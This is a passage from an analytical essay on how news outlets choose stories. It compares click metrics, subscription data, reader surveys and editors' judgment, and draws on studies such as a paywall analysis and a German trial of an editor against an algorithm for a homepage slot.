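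People in the control group spent about as long on the app whichever version they had, including the negative one. After the incentives ended, they also used it as much as the people who could customise. But they were less satisfied with their news. A developer who compared only usage would have concluded that customisation made no difference.

Much of the gap in satisfaction came from members of the control group who were given negative or politically slanted versions, which most readers of the Associated Press don't get, so the result doesn't show that customised news is better than ordinary news. The label may also have helped, since few people like to think they prefer opinions to facts. But participants kept choosing the version after days of reading. Customisation left readers better off in their own judgment, but Chopra and colleagues found no effect on factual knowledge or political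 polarisation, which is unsurprising when every version reports the same facts.

Outside an experiment, dissatisfied readers can stop reading. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2026, 42% of people across its 48 markets said they sometimes or often avoid the news, about the same as in 2025 but well above the 29% in 2017. In the 46 markets with comparable figures, the share who were very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% in 2021 to just under 46%. According to Capozza and colleagues, people who avoid the news are especially likely to complain that it is negative and repetitive.

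These people resemble the user in the model who stays away because visits leave them worse off. An outlet that looks only at clicks will miss them because they no longer click. But the trend is weak evidence that chasing engagement drove them away, since grim events may put people off the news however well editors choose it. Avoidance rose by nine percentage points in Norway in 2026, and the Reuters Institute suggests as likely causes the crisis over Greenland and heavy coverage of two scandals involving the crown princess.

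### What readers will pay for

Most people think harder about spending money than about clicking. *What do news readers want?* (Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman, 2026) uses the records of an unnamed daily newspaper in a large US city from January 2020 to December 2023. The records include about 605 million article visits and more than 55 million occasions on which a paywall stopped someone from reading an article.

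The newspaper let non-subscribers read between two and four articles in any period of 30 or 60 days, and changed these limits several times. A subscription offer then covered the text of any further article. The site never showed readers how many free articles they had left, and technical faults sometimes switched the meter off, so it was hard to predict when the paywall would appear.

That unpredictability makes the study possible. A woman and a man with similar reading histories might both open the hospital story. The paywall stops her, but he has a free article left because an earlier visit has just dropped out of the 30-day count. He can read the story without subscribing, so he would subscribe only for what the newspaper will publish later. She would also get this story by subscribing. The difference in subscription rates between readers like her and readers like him therefore reflects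 what the story is worth to them, along with any effect of the interruption itself. The interruption is the same for every article, so comparing these differences across kinds of article shows which kinds readers value more.

This works only if who meets the paywall is more or less random among people with similar histories. It isn't random among all readers, because frequent visitors reach the limit more often and also like the newspaper more. Martin and colleagues therefore sorted visits into three groups by how much the person had read recently. People in the most active group were about 105 times as likely to subscribe at a paywall as those in the least active. Popular articles attract many casual visitors who almost never subscribe, so without this step they would look less valuable than they are. The results were similar when Martin and colleagues also accounted for the kinds of article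 each person had read before.

They estimate that readers would pay roughly twice as much for the average article by a local news reporter as for one by an entertainment reporter. The local news staff covered subjects such as politics, schools and the local economy. The newspaper's syndicated advice columns drew the most traffic, but people who hit the paywall on an advice column were considerably less likely to subscribe. But health articles did well on both clicks and payment, perhaps because the data cover the pandemic.

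Readers also read about twice as much after subscribing, with a larger share going to columns and entertainment and a smaller share to health, politics and the economy. Martin and colleagues take this to mean that before subscribing, readers had been saving their limited supply of articles for the subjects they valued most. The shifts are small, around one percentage point or less for each subject. Some may have happened anyway, if people subscribed during an election or an outbreak that later died down.

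Martin and colleagues then asked how the newspaper would assign the same number of journalists if it cared only about traffic or only about subscriptions. In their model, adding reporters to a beat (an area of coverage) produces more articles, each less interesting than the last. They used the model to search for the best allocation under each goal.

| Beat | Goal: traffic | Goal: subscriptions |
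| --- | --- | --- |
| Local news | shrinks | grows |
| Business | shrinks | grows |
| Local events | shrinks | grows |
| Sport | shrinks | grows |
| Entertainment | grows a lot | shrinks |
| Health | grows | grows |
| Crime | shrinks | shrinks |

Sports coverage grows when the goal is subscriptions, so paying readers wanted more than public affairs. These allocations don't account for differences in journalists' pay. Politics and business reporters earn about 30% more than sports and entertainment reporters, according to salary estimates from a commercial database built mostly on LinkedIn profiles.

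When Martin and colleagues accounted for salaries, they found that an additional reporter cost more than she brought in from digital subscriptions, on every beat and at every staffing level they tried. Health reporters came closest to covering their cost. The comparison leaves out print sales and advertising, so some reporters may still bring in more than they cost. But what readers are willing to pay online, even for the coverage they value most, would not support the newsroom by itself.

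The study makes a strong case that traffic understates how much likely subscribers value public affairs coverage, but it is less clear that this holds for readers in general. The least active group accounts for about half of all visits and almost never subscribes. If a hundred thousand of these readers each get a little pleasure from an advice column, their combined benefit could exceed that of the few hundred who would pay for a report on the school board. Measuring value by what readers will pay also gives more weight to the preferences of rich readers than to those of poor ones.

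### When engagement is a good guide

Editors can probably learn something from clicks about what readers like. Most people who open a football report like football, and an outlet that notices this can save them from searching for the next one. Capozza and colleagues point out that paying attention to what readers look at needn't distort the news, since even an outlet that cared only about its readers might choose to report the most newsworthy events.

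The best recent evidence on matching items to people comes from films and television. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) models the choices of two million Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. It estimates that viewing would fall by 12% if Netflix showed everyone the most popular titles, by 16% if it showed random ones, and by 4% if it went back to the kind of system it used a decade earlier.

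They also asked why a user who gets a recommendation is so much more likely to watch the title than an average user who doesn't. About 51% of the difference arose because the system picks people who were already inclined to watch. Another 42% came from targeting, meaning that a recommendation has more effect on the people who receive it than it would on others. Only 7% came from the effect that displaying the title would have on anybody. The titles that gained most were in the middle, which appeal strongly to some people and not at all to others. Good matching should produce this pattern. If the system worked mainly by showing people titles until they gave in, the 7% share would be much larger.

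But a system that matched people precisely to whatever they personally find hard to stop watching would produce the same figures. Zielnicki and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix or had been paid by it, cite other work in which engagement and variety are associated with satisfaction and subscriber retention. They decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit.

Netflix also differs from a free news site in two ways that should bring engagement closer to value. First, its users pay every month, so those who regret the time they spent watching have a regular reason to cancel, which gives the company a reason to care about that regret. Second, most people watch dramas for enjoyment, whereas people read the news partly to find things out. Viewers may want nothing more from an episode than ten absorbing minutes, but ten absorbing minutes with an article are a poor measure of whether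 a reader now understands the hospital's waiting list.

### Return visits, subscriptions and surveys

Many publishers no longer treat reach as their main measure of success and now look at how deeply a smaller, loyal audience engages, according to the Reuters Institute. Return visits are an obvious measure of this. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so a return visit carries information that session length does not.

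The same model also shows that return visits reveal little about how much users benefit. The user comes back whenever the expected benefit is above zero, whether it is 3 or 0.1. In the table of increasingly moreish content, return visits would stay high until the benefit had disappeared, and then they would collapse. A platform could therefore have a high return rate while giving its users almost nothing. Return visits are also hard to credit to particular stories, because a reader who comes back on Thursday may have liked any of the things she read on Tuesday. People also return for reasons unrelated to quality. Capozza and colleagues describe platforms that people use mainly because everybody else is there, so someone may visit daily and still prefer that the platform didn't exist.

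Subscribing takes more thought than clicking, and the paywall study suggests that subscriptions favour public affairs more than clicks do. But most of the money comes from renewals, which happen automatically. The newspaper's most common offer cost 99 cents for three months and $14 a month after that. Martin and colleagues calculate that the most profitable introductory price would have been zero, because renewals bring in much more than the introductory payments. They suggest that the newspaper charges the 99 cents only to get readers' card details for renewals. About half of subscribers stayed for at least a month after the introductory period, and more than a quarter were still there after six months. Some of them valued the newspaper, and others had presumably forgotten to cancel. Automatic billing and awkward cancellation make renewals a less reliable sign of value, as Capozza and colleagues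 note, and staff could meet a renewal target by making it harder to cancel.

Newsrooms can also easily credit a subscription to the wrong article. For the most active non-subscribers, Martin and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the value of subscribing lay in access to everything else the newspaper would publish, and only about 5% in the article behind the paywall. They can isolate that 5% by comparing people who met a paywall with people who did not. A newsroom can't isolate it by counting which article people were reading when they signed up, or by crediting everything a subscriber read in the previous month, as the Seattle Times does. An outlet also learns little about non-payers from subscriptions, and Capozza and colleagues report that only one American in five pays for any online news.

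Surveys can ask readers directly what they value, including readers who will never pay. But Capozza and colleagues note that few people answer, those who do aren't typical, and the results arrive too late to help with today's front page. They also note that answers depend on the wording of the question and that people tend to give answers that make them look good. A reader who clicked on a celebrity divorce story out of boredom may still be bored when rating it, so survey answers don't always reflect considered judgment. Some platforms nevertheless already use them in their rankings.

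The customisation experiment gives some reason to trust what people say they want. Before seeing the app, participants answered questions about what was wrong with the news. Those who called it too opinionated later spent more time in "Facts Only", and those who called it too complex used the simpler version more. In the control group, the same complaints did not predict how long people used the version they were given, except for "Facts Only". People's stated preferences were fairly accurate, but they showed up in behaviour mainly when people could act on them.

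Asking people to choose again is a compromise between surveying them and observing their behaviour. Capozza and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment by Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, who found that the pages people followed were more extreme and less reliable than the pages they said they wanted, partly because they had not updated their subscriptions. When the researchers asked them to choose their sources again, the news they consumed became less slanted, and the change persisted. A news site could similarly ask readers once a year which subjects they want to see more of. This would help editors learn about subjects and sources, but not whether a particular story was any good.

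### Benefits to people who never read the story

All these measures are meant to capture private value, or what a story is worth to its reader. Even a perfect measure of private value would leave out civic benefit. Capozza and colleagues cite evidence of this benefit. Politicians do less for their constituents in areas with less newspaper coverage, and towns have faced higher borrowing costs after a local newspaper closed, probably because lenders expect weaker scrutiny of the council.

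Readers have little reason to consider such effects when they decide what to click on or pay for. At the newspaper that Martin and colleagues studied, the beats with the most civic benefit were also among those that likely subscribers valued most, so aiming for subscriptions would lead the newsroom to roughly the right coverage. That won't hold for every subject. A report on conditions in a county jail might do a great deal of good and attract no subscribers, since the people it helps are unlikely to be customers.

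Even when readers value the same articles that benefit the public, their payments don't cover the cost. Martin and colleagues estimate that a donor or government would have to provide about $11,000 a year for the newspaper to publish one more investigative article without losing money. The subsidy is around $25,000 each for the first 20 to 30 additional articles a year, and more than $100,000 by the 55th, because good subjects become harder to find. Whether the subsidy is worthwhile depends on an investigation's value to the city, which can't be measured from the newspaper's records of clicks and payments.

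## Are editors a better guide to readers' interests?

An editor can consider things that a click log doesn't record. When the hospital story comes in, she can ask how it might help people who will never read it. She may also know that the hospital's board votes on its budget on Thursday, or that last year's figures defined waiting differently.

An editor also has to justify her choices. A colleague can ask at the morning meeting why she put a story second, a superior can overrule her, and both can appeal to professional norms about what the public ought to know. Nobody at X can justify showing a particular post in this way, because no one there chose to show it.

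Editors can do all this, but Mr. Gates's notes on the stories he rejected show that they don't always do it.

### What else shapes editors' choices

News values favour conflict, bad news and elites, which is why Galtung regarded his own list of them as a warning. A story can meet most of these criteria without leaving any reader better off, and a slow improvement in hospital care meets hardly any of them. Before newsrooms had dashboards of audience data, Gans also found that most editors assumed whatever interested them would interest the audience.

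That assumption works badly for readers who are unlike the editors. Dmitry Shishkin, a former digital editor of the BBC World Service, told a webinar held by the publishers' association WAN-IFRA that many news sites' coverage is heavily skewed towards men. This is one manager's impression, and it doesn't show how much of the skew comes from who edits the news and how much from who already reads it.

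Advertisers and owners have their own interests. Capozza and colleagues cite work by David Strömberg in which groups worth more to advertisers get more coverage, and a model by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat in which a government can buy the press's silence more cheaply when few owners control it. But they also cite a study of US daily newspapers by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that readers' tastes explained about 20% of the variation in political slant, while the owner's identity explained far less.

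The public suspects that owners have more influence than that. In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), people in the United States and Australia rated media owners as having more influence on the news than politicians, advertisers or any other group listed. Both findings could be right, because Gentzkow and Shapiro measured slant by comparing newspapers' language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, a method that can't detect a story about the owner's business that never ran.

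### The news gap

Pablo Boczkowski, a communication researcher, compared the stories journalists feature with the stories readers click. He described his method in *The Divergent Online News Preferences of Journalists and Readers* (Boczkowski, 2010). He treated the first ten stories on a homepage as the journalists' choices and the ten most viewed as the readers', then calculated the share of each list about public affairs, meaning politics, economics, business and international matters. If six of the featured stories and four of the most viewed are about public affairs, the gap is 20 percentage points.

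With Limor Peer, he found gaps of 13 points at Yahoo News and the Seattle Post-Intelligencer, 14 at CNN and 17 at the Chicago Tribune. With Eugenia Mitchelstein and Martin Walter, he studied the sites of 11 leading newspapers in Western Europe and Latin America, where the gap averaged 19 points. It ranged from 9 at Clarín in Argentina to 30 at the Guardian, but the average barely differed between the two regions or between conservative and liberal papers. In every case, journalists chose more public affairs stories than readers did.

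Editors' and readers' choices may influence each other, so Boczkowski and Peer repeated the US analysis without the stories that appeared on both lists. The gaps grew by an average of 19 points, which Boczkowski took as a sign that the two groups' independent preferences were strikingly different. But removing shared stories automatically widens any gap. If the two lists in the example had five stories in common, removing them would leave five on each list. The difference would still be two stories, but that would now be 40 points instead of 20. The original gaps are therefore better evidence.

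The gap also changes with the political calendar. In *An Occasionally Informed Public Misses Too Much*, Boczkowski and Mitchelstein (2013) compared the same two weeks each autumn at six US news sites.

| Year | Election | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | Presidential | 8% |
| 2009 | None | 50% |
| 2010 | Midterm | 23% |
| 2011 | None | 51% |
| 2012 | Presidential | 10% |

The two researchers don't say whether these figures are percentage points, so comparing them with the earlier ones is risky. But most of the movement clearly came from readers, whose demand for public affairs news varied more than twice as much as journalists' supply. Argentina's political crisis in 2008 also narrowed the gap, according to LSE's *Book Review* (2014) of their book *The News Gap*.

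Diez-Gracia and Sánchez-García (2025), in *When digital audiences disregard the journalistic agenda*, reviewed 25 studies and concluded that the gap is real and appears across many platforms, though researchers have no standard way to measure it. The replications are not fully independent, since Boczkowski was an author of 46% of the publications. The review searched for terms such as "news gap", so it could easily have missed research that found no gap and didn't use those terms.

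### Why the gap doesn't show who is right

A list of the most-viewed stories can misrepresent what people read. Suppose each of 1,000 readers opens one light story and two on public affairs. The site has ten light stories, which get 100 readers each, and 40 public affairs stories, which get 50 each. The ten most-viewed stories are then all light, even though two-thirds of the views went to public affairs. Real readers may well prefer sport, but these lists alone can't show whether they do.

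The categories are also a poor guide to value. In the 2011 period, the only story on all six most-viewed lists was Penn State's dismissal of its football coach, Joe Paterno, after prosecutors accused one of his assistants of child abuse. Boczkowski and Mitchelstein contrast this story with the Greek debt crisis and the Republican primary, which journalists were featuring, but how a public university responds to allegations of child abuse is surely a matter of public concern.

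Even a correctly measured gap has more than one explanation. Readers may be neglecting news they would be glad to have read, or they may be sensibly leaving politics to others until they have a decision to make. The sociologist Michael Schudson calls the second pattern monitorial citizenship, and describes such people as "apparently inactive, but poised for action if action is required". The gap narrows before elections, which fits this second explanation quite well. Boczkowski and Mitchelstein argue that a steady supply of political news in quiet periods wastes reporting resources, but also that people who ignore it then lack the background to judge what is at stake in an election. These two conclusions are in tension. Monitorial citizens still need somebody to keep watch, because they can't respond to a hospital missing its targets three years running unless a reporter has been counting.

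Surveys give a different picture of the disagreement. Pew Research Center's *Press Coverage and Public Interest* (2011) compared each week's US news coverage in 2010 with the story that people said they were following most closely.

| Story | Share of coverage | Share of public following it most closely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiti earthquake, three weeks after peak coverage | 8% | 38% |
| Gulf oil spill, within a month of the well's capping | 3% | 44% |
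| Health care law, within three weeks of signing | 3% | 33% |
| Removal of General McChrystal, week of 21 June | 21% | 7% |
| Firing of the official Shirley Sherrod, week of 19 July | 14% | 8% |
| Midterm campaign, week of 13 September | 30% | 11% |

In these cases, the public kept following a serious subject after the press had moved on. Of the nine stories that got far more coverage than public interest, seven mattered mainly to people in Washington, and several were partly about the media. Journalists seem to have been writing for their own circle. But the two columns measure different things, and people who follow a story closely don't necessarily want more articles about it. There may also have been little new to report about a capped oil well. People may overstate their interest in earthquake victims to an interviewer, and clicks may understate it.

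### When metrics corrected the editors

In one documented case, editors at the BBC World Service misjudged their audience. From 2016 to 2018 the service asked users what they wanted from news, according to WAN-IFRA (2021), and it came to work with six needs: "update me", "educate me", "give me perspective", "amuse me", "inspire me" and "keep me on trend". Shishkin's team then analysed three months of each newsroom's output. At the Russian service, 70% of stories were "update me" pieces, and these brought in 7% of page views, according to *How BBC World Service engages younger audiences by fulfilling six reader needs*. The other stories therefore averaged about 31 times as many views each.

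Shishkin's remedy was to have editors suggest three headlines for each need on a given topic, so that the topic could meet a different need. On this account, editors were right that readers cared about serious subjects but wrong to assume that they mostly wanted the latest development. Page views exaggerate the mistake somewhat, because readers can often get an update from the headline without clicking. Shishkin also led the reform and now teaches it as a consultant. Still, these caveats probably don't account for all of a 31 to 1 difference, and editors who never looked at the figures could have missed it for years.

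The usual reply is that a dashboard counts only the people who visit the site. Suppose 80% of a site's visitors are men. A story on maternity care is opened by 2% of the men and 10% of the women, and one on football transfer rumours by 5% of the men and 3% of the women. On the dashboard, the football story leads by 4.6% to 3.6%. In a town with equal numbers of men and women, the maternity story would lead by 6% to 4%. An editor who chooses stories by clicks will make the site even less attractive to the women who don't visit it.

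Absent readers may have as much to gain as anyone. *Tracing Knowledge Gaps* (2025), which combined surveys with records of online behaviour in Switzerland and Germany, found that less-educated people read less news about COVID-19 but learned at least as much from what they did see. Low demand can also come from habit. Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment by Yuyu Chen and David Yang, who gave Chinese students free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone barely changed how much foreign news the students read, but access with brief encouragement created a lasting demand. Editors don't see absent readers either, but they can decide to look for them, as Shishkin urged newsrooms to do with women.

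### The charge of paternalism

An editor who puts a hospital story above a celebrity divorce because it will do readers good seems to be treating adults as unable to choose for themselves. Boczkowski quotes the sociologist Robert Park, who observed decades ago that people like to publish what is "edifying" and to read what is interesting. Boczkowski argues that elite outlets could once afford to publish edifying stories because advertisers had no other way to reach their audience. That readers put up with these stories was therefore never much evidence that they agreed with the editors' choices.

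The charge is fair when the editor's only reason is the reader's own good and the reader, on reflection, disagrees. It is less convincing when she thinks publicity may get other patients treated sooner, because she is then asking for readers' attention on someone else's behalf, without claiming to know their interests better than they do.

Readers may have asked for an editor's judgment. In *My friends, editors, algorithms, and I* (Thurman, Moeller and colleagues, 2019), a product manager at the Financial Times said the newspaper's research showed that paying users "really want the FT view". This fits the paywall study's finding that likely subscribers value hard news more than its traffic suggests. But readers who leave the choice of stories to editors can still object to how editors choose. *Value of BBC News* found that the British public wanted the BBC to cover stories that are important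 to society, and to reflect society's views rather than the BBC's own internal ones.

### What audiences say about editors and algorithms

Thurman and colleagues analysed a survey of 53,314 people in 26 countries from early 2016. Respondents judged whether each of three methods was "a good way to get news": selection by editors and journalists, automatic selection based on the respondent's past consumption, and automatic selection based on friends' consumption. Selection by past consumption came slightly ahead of editors overall, and selection by friends' consumption came last. Editors came first in six countries, including Germany, France and Brazil. People who trusted news less were less keen on all three methods, but the link was strongest for editors.

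When the Reuters Institute asked again for *Attitudes towards algorithms and their impact on news* (2023), 30% of respondents approved of news selection based on their past consumption, 27% of selection by editors and 19% of selection based on their friends' consumption. All three figures had fallen by a few points since 2016, mostly because more people had no view either way. People who approved of one method tended to approve of the others (correlations of about 0.5), a pattern the institute calls "generalised scepticism". 48% worried that more personalised news would make them miss important information.

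Later surveys asked related questions. Press Gazette reports that in 2025, 49% of respondents were comfortable with sites or apps that automatically select news for them, compared with 43% for social media. The Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025) reports that comfort was higher for weather, music and television, and that some of those who objected feared missing important stories. In 2026, trust in news fell to 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. If approval of editors is still linked to trust in news, it has probably not recovered.

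These answers show that editors can't assume the public regards them as the better judge, but not that algorithms serve readers better. Survey respondents did not compare two sets of stories, as readers could in a German trial of an editor against an algorithm. The wording may also favour the algorithm by prompting people to endorse their own past choices. The 2016 survey excluded anyone who had not consumed news in the previous month, which in Canada was 12% of respondents.

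Surveys can give very different impressions depending on what they ask. The Media Leader reports that 84% of people in a survey by Newsworks, a British newspaper trade body, agreed that human editorial judgment is becoming more important in an age of AI. Someone could agree with that and still think editors choose badly.

### Combining two imperfect proxies

Editorial judgment and clicks are both proxies for reader welfare. Editors can consider consequences that clicks don't measure, but their choices also reflect their own tastes, those of their colleagues and sometimes those of their publication's owners. Clicks are free of most of those biases, but they reflect impulse and curiosity.

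Whether it helps to use both depends on how good each one is and how far they make the same mistakes. Take the earlier example of an editor choosing 100 stories out of 1,000. Let e be the correlation between the editor's scores and value, c the correlation between clicks and value, and s the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the newsroom standardises both scores, averages them and publishes the top 100, then

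average value ≈ 1.75 × (e + c) / √(2 + 2s)

With e fixed at 0.3, the editor alone achieves 0.53.

| Clicks and value (c) | Clicks and editor (s) | Clicks alone | Both averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.12 |

Combining two equally good guides works much better than using either alone if they rarely agree, but adds almost nothing if they nearly always agree. If clicks are a much worse guide than the editor, giving both equal weight is worse than relying on the editor alone, so the newsroom should give clicks less weight. If clicks are negatively related to a story's value, the newsroom should ignore them or even count them against the story. The same applies to the editor's judgment when it is the worse guide.

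The news gap suggests that editors' choices differ from readers' clicks often enough to make combining the two worth trying, though the difference alone doesn't show that both are useful guides to readers' interests. Combining them also helps less if an editor checks the click data before scoring a story, because her scores then repeat information already in the clicks. A newsroom would do better to record her scores first.

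Averaging editors' judgments with click data can't remove errors the two share. Bad news was the most common news value in the British front pages that Harcup and O'Neill studied, and negative words increased clicks at Upworthy, so a combined score could favor bad news as much as either one alone. Both can also leave out people who have stopped reading. To correct for that, a newsroom has to ask those people what they need.

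## What happens when editors and algorithms share a page?

A newsroom can use both an editor's judgment and click data by dividing up the homepage, so that editors choose the stories for some positions and software chooses the rest. How well this works depends on where each makes the better choice. A German news site tested this with the fourth story on its homepage.

### The fourth slot

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) reports an experiment on a news site that had more than 20 million visitors a month and no paywall, and earned most of its money from advertising. Its editors kept about 80 articles on the homepage, one below the other. From December 2017 until the following spring, the site decided at random on each visit whether to show the editors' order or a version in which an algorithm picked the fourth story. The first three stories were the same in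 both. The algorithm could only pick an article that editors had placed further down, and it typically moved that article up about ten places. The site did not tell readers about the experiment.

The most detailed figures, covering about 155 million visits, come from Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), a draft with the same title. The algorithm adapted a method that Google engineers had published for Google News. It sorted articles into several hundred narrow categories, estimated how likely the reader was to click in each, and took an article from the category with the highest estimate. So it predicted interest in a subject, not in a particular story. In simplified form, each category's score was

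score = g × (n × r + G) / (n + G)

Here g is general interest, the category's share of everyone's recent clicks, and n is the number of past clicks the site has recorded for this reader. Her personal interest, r, is the category's share of her own clicks divided by its share of everyone's clicks. G is a constant that acts like a number of imaginary clicks by an average reader. When n is 0, the fraction equals 1 and she gets whatever is popular. As n grows, her own habits count for more.

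Suppose football gets 8% of recent clicks and health gets 4%, and G is 10. A reader clicks on health three times as often as the average person and on football half as often.

| Her clicks on record | Football score | Health score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| 50 | 4.7% | 10.7% |

The algorithm shows the reader football until she has made five clicks, after which it ranks health higher. Before then, an editor who knows nothing about her might well choose better.

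### Where each did better

| Visits compared | Clicks on the algorithm's choice, relative to the editors' |
| --- | --- |
| All visits | −1.1% |
| Repeat visitors, each compared with their own other visits | +3.75% |
| Readers with about 50 earlier visits | +18.5% |
| The fifth of days with the biggest surges in demand | about −3% |
| Six days when a fault cut off new personal data | −11% |

People usually quote the algorithm's gain of about 4%. That figure comes from comparing each reader's visits under the algorithm with the same reader's visits under the editors, so it excludes anyone who came only once. The comparison therefore uses about 17 million fewer visits and leaves out the readers the algorithm had no earlier data on. Across all visits, the algorithm drew slightly fewer clicks than the editors, so an outlet that gave it the slot for every reader should have expected a small loss.

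The gain is small in absolute terms. The fourth story got about 28 clicks per 1,000 visits, so a 4% gain is about one more click per 1,000. For readers with 50 earlier visits, the gain was about five more clicks per 1,000, and further visits added little. The editors did better for readers with up to three earlier visits, and the algorithm did better from around five. The crossover point is uncertain. In *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors*, an account of a 2019 version of the study, Aeppel put it at about ten visits.

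When the algorithm had no history to go on, its bad choices also reduced clicks on the other stories, so readers were not simply skipping the fourth story and opening the fifth.

The algorithm matched the editors for readers whose reading was close to the average, even without any personal data. Readers with unusual tastes got worse recommendations at first, but theirs improved more as the data accumulated.

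The fault occurred because someone had mistakenly fixed the year as 2017 in the code. The algorithm therefore received no new personal data from 1 to 6 January 2018, and its results got worse each day. A few days can matter because, with several hundred categories, an interest can be as narrow as one running story and may end when the story does. The algorithm also had no personal data all week on readers who first visited in January. Results worsened less for readers with a longer history before the fault.

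Editors did better compared with the algorithm when the news was surprising. That winter, German parties were negotiating a coalition and German athletes were winning gold medals at the Winter Olympics. On gold-medal days, the algorithm's version drew fewer clicks on sport in the fourth slot than the editors' version. On days with coalition news, the algorithm's version still drew more clicks on politics, but its lead shrank. An editor knows in the morning that a final is on that afternoon, but click data can reflect the result only after readers have started looking for it.

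The published article reports the same pattern, with the editor doing relatively better when personal data are scarce and when preferences vary more. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation* (2023), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, adds that experienced editors did better than inexperienced ones. Peukert and colleagues calculate that the best combination of editor and algorithm would raise clicks by up to 13%. No reader in the trial saw such a combination, but the gain is plausible because the editor and the algorithm failed in different cases and a site can tell in advance whether a visitor is new.

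The draft's revenue estimate is harder to accept. It assumes that automating the whole homepage would raise clicks by 3.75%, which would bring in about $18,000 a month, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist. The estimate applies a result from one position to the entire page, including the top three stories, which the algorithm never touched, and ignores the loss from one-time visitors.

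### A narrower range of subjects

Claussen and colleagues also checked whether the algorithm made people's reading less varied. They used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists normally use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. For each reader, they took the share of clicks that went to each broad subject, such as politics or sport, squared the shares and added them up:

index = 10,000 × Σ (share of clicks on each subject)²

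A reader who clicks on only one subject scores 10,000 on the index, and one who divides her clicks equally among four scores 2,500. Each reader got two scores, one for visits under the algorithm and one for visits under the editors. For clicks on the fourth story, the index averaged about 7,500 and was 6% higher under the algorithm. For a reader with only two subjects, that increase would be like going from an 85–15 split of clicks to about 88–12.

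The effect grew as people visited more often, and it was larger for those who had read narrowly before the trial. Claussen and colleagues describe this as sending readers down a "rabbit hole", a strong term for a shift of this size in one slot. The average score was already high, partly because people rarely clicked in that slot and anyone with a single click automatically scores 10,000. Still, the formula should produce a shift in this direction, since it favors subjects a person has read before and has no term for variety. A study of a Dutch newspaper got a different result on variety, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

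### A contest judged by clicks

The algorithm optimised only for clicks, and clicks were also the measure of success. The editors may have had other aims. Suppose an editor puts a story about hospital waiting times fourth, and the algorithm replaces it with a transfer rumour for a football fan. If he clicks, the algorithm scores higher, even if he would have been glad to learn about the waiting times from the headline alone.

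Claussen and colleagues argue that the editors and the algorithm had similar aims. The site's editors watched their dashboards, and the subjects they put on the homepage most often also got the most clicks. But an article gets clicks partly because it is on the homepage, so this correlation is weak evidence of what the editors wanted. They concede that if the editors did not care about clicks, the estimates in their draft would overstate the value of the algorithm's data.

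Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) registered the trial as *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* more than a year after it ended and listed clicks as the only primary outcome. The trial is good evidence that editors and algorithms have complementary skills at predicting clicks. For the earlier calculation about combining two guides, though, it provides little evidence of how well either one tracks what readers value.

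### How newsrooms divide the page

Newsrooms have since given software very different shares of the homepage. At VG, a Norwegian national news site, editors assemble most of it by hand. *Empowering Editors* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that fills some of the places for soft news behind the paywall. The New York Times gives software a larger share, according to *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (Nieman Lab, 2024), by Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the paper. In October 2018, the Swedish group MittMedia handed over everything but the top three stories, according to *What happens when bots become editors?*

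Schibsted, which owns VG, also owns the Norwegian daily Aftenposten, whose staff describe its system in GXpress' *Filtered content for you… even if you're in a minority* (2025). The Norwegian local newspaper group Amedia tried full automation at one of its titles, Tønsbergs Blad. According to INMA's *Trusting the Machine* (2026), Amedia's presentation of the same name was a finalist for a 2026 INMA award.

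| News site | Placed by editors | Placed by software | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VG | Most of the page | Some paywalled soft news | 3% of showings clicked, against 2% for editors' choices |
| The New York Times | Just over half | Nearly half | Higher engagement, no figure |
| MittMedia | Top three stories | The rest | Click-through rate up 50% |
| Aftenposten | 3 of 100 teasers | 97 of 100 | Click-through rate up 23.5% in a year |
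| Tønsbergs Blad | Pinned stories | The rest | Click-through rate up 16% |

The click-through rate is the share of showings that lead to a click. Most of these gains are much larger than the German one. Sen told Aeppel that algorithms don't produce the 40% or 50% rise in engagement that some researchers had expected, but MittMedia reported a rise of that size.

The comparisons behind the newsrooms' figures are mostly weaker. Aftenposten compared one year with the next. Its rate had risen by only 3.6% the year before, which suggests that personalisation helped, but the news also differed between the years. The VG figures are rounded so heavily that the true gap could be close to zero. They also come from an observational study of one month, in which editors chose their articles first.

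Automation can also raise clicks without predicting anyone's taste. Suppose a returning reader sees 20 stories and has already read five of them. She has a 3% chance of clicking on each story she hasn't read and won't reopen the others, so she averages 0.45 clicks per visit. If software replaces the five old stories with unread ones, her average rises by a third, to 0.60. Amedia found that a simple list of stories popular with a subscriber's age group, gender and area, leaving out any she had already seen, got 70–80% more clicks than stories placed by hand. Such a list contains only stories that have already proved popular, while an editor has to place new stories before anyone has clicked on them.

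### Reserved slots

In the most common arrangement, used in the German trial, editors choose the stories at the top of the page for everyone, and software selects the ones that follow for each reader. The New York Times tells readers in *Personalization* (2023) that it aims to offer a shared news judgment on the day's most important news.

Reserved slots protect only a few stories, and the number can shrink. In 2023, Schibsted wrote that Aftenposten's editors chose the top five or six stories by hand. By 2025 they chose three, according to The Fix's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization* (2025). If the hospital story is the fourth most important of the day, it no longer has a guaranteed place. It can still rank high, because Aftenposten's journalists give each article a news value that feeds into the ranking, but its position depends on how much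 weight the formula gives that value.

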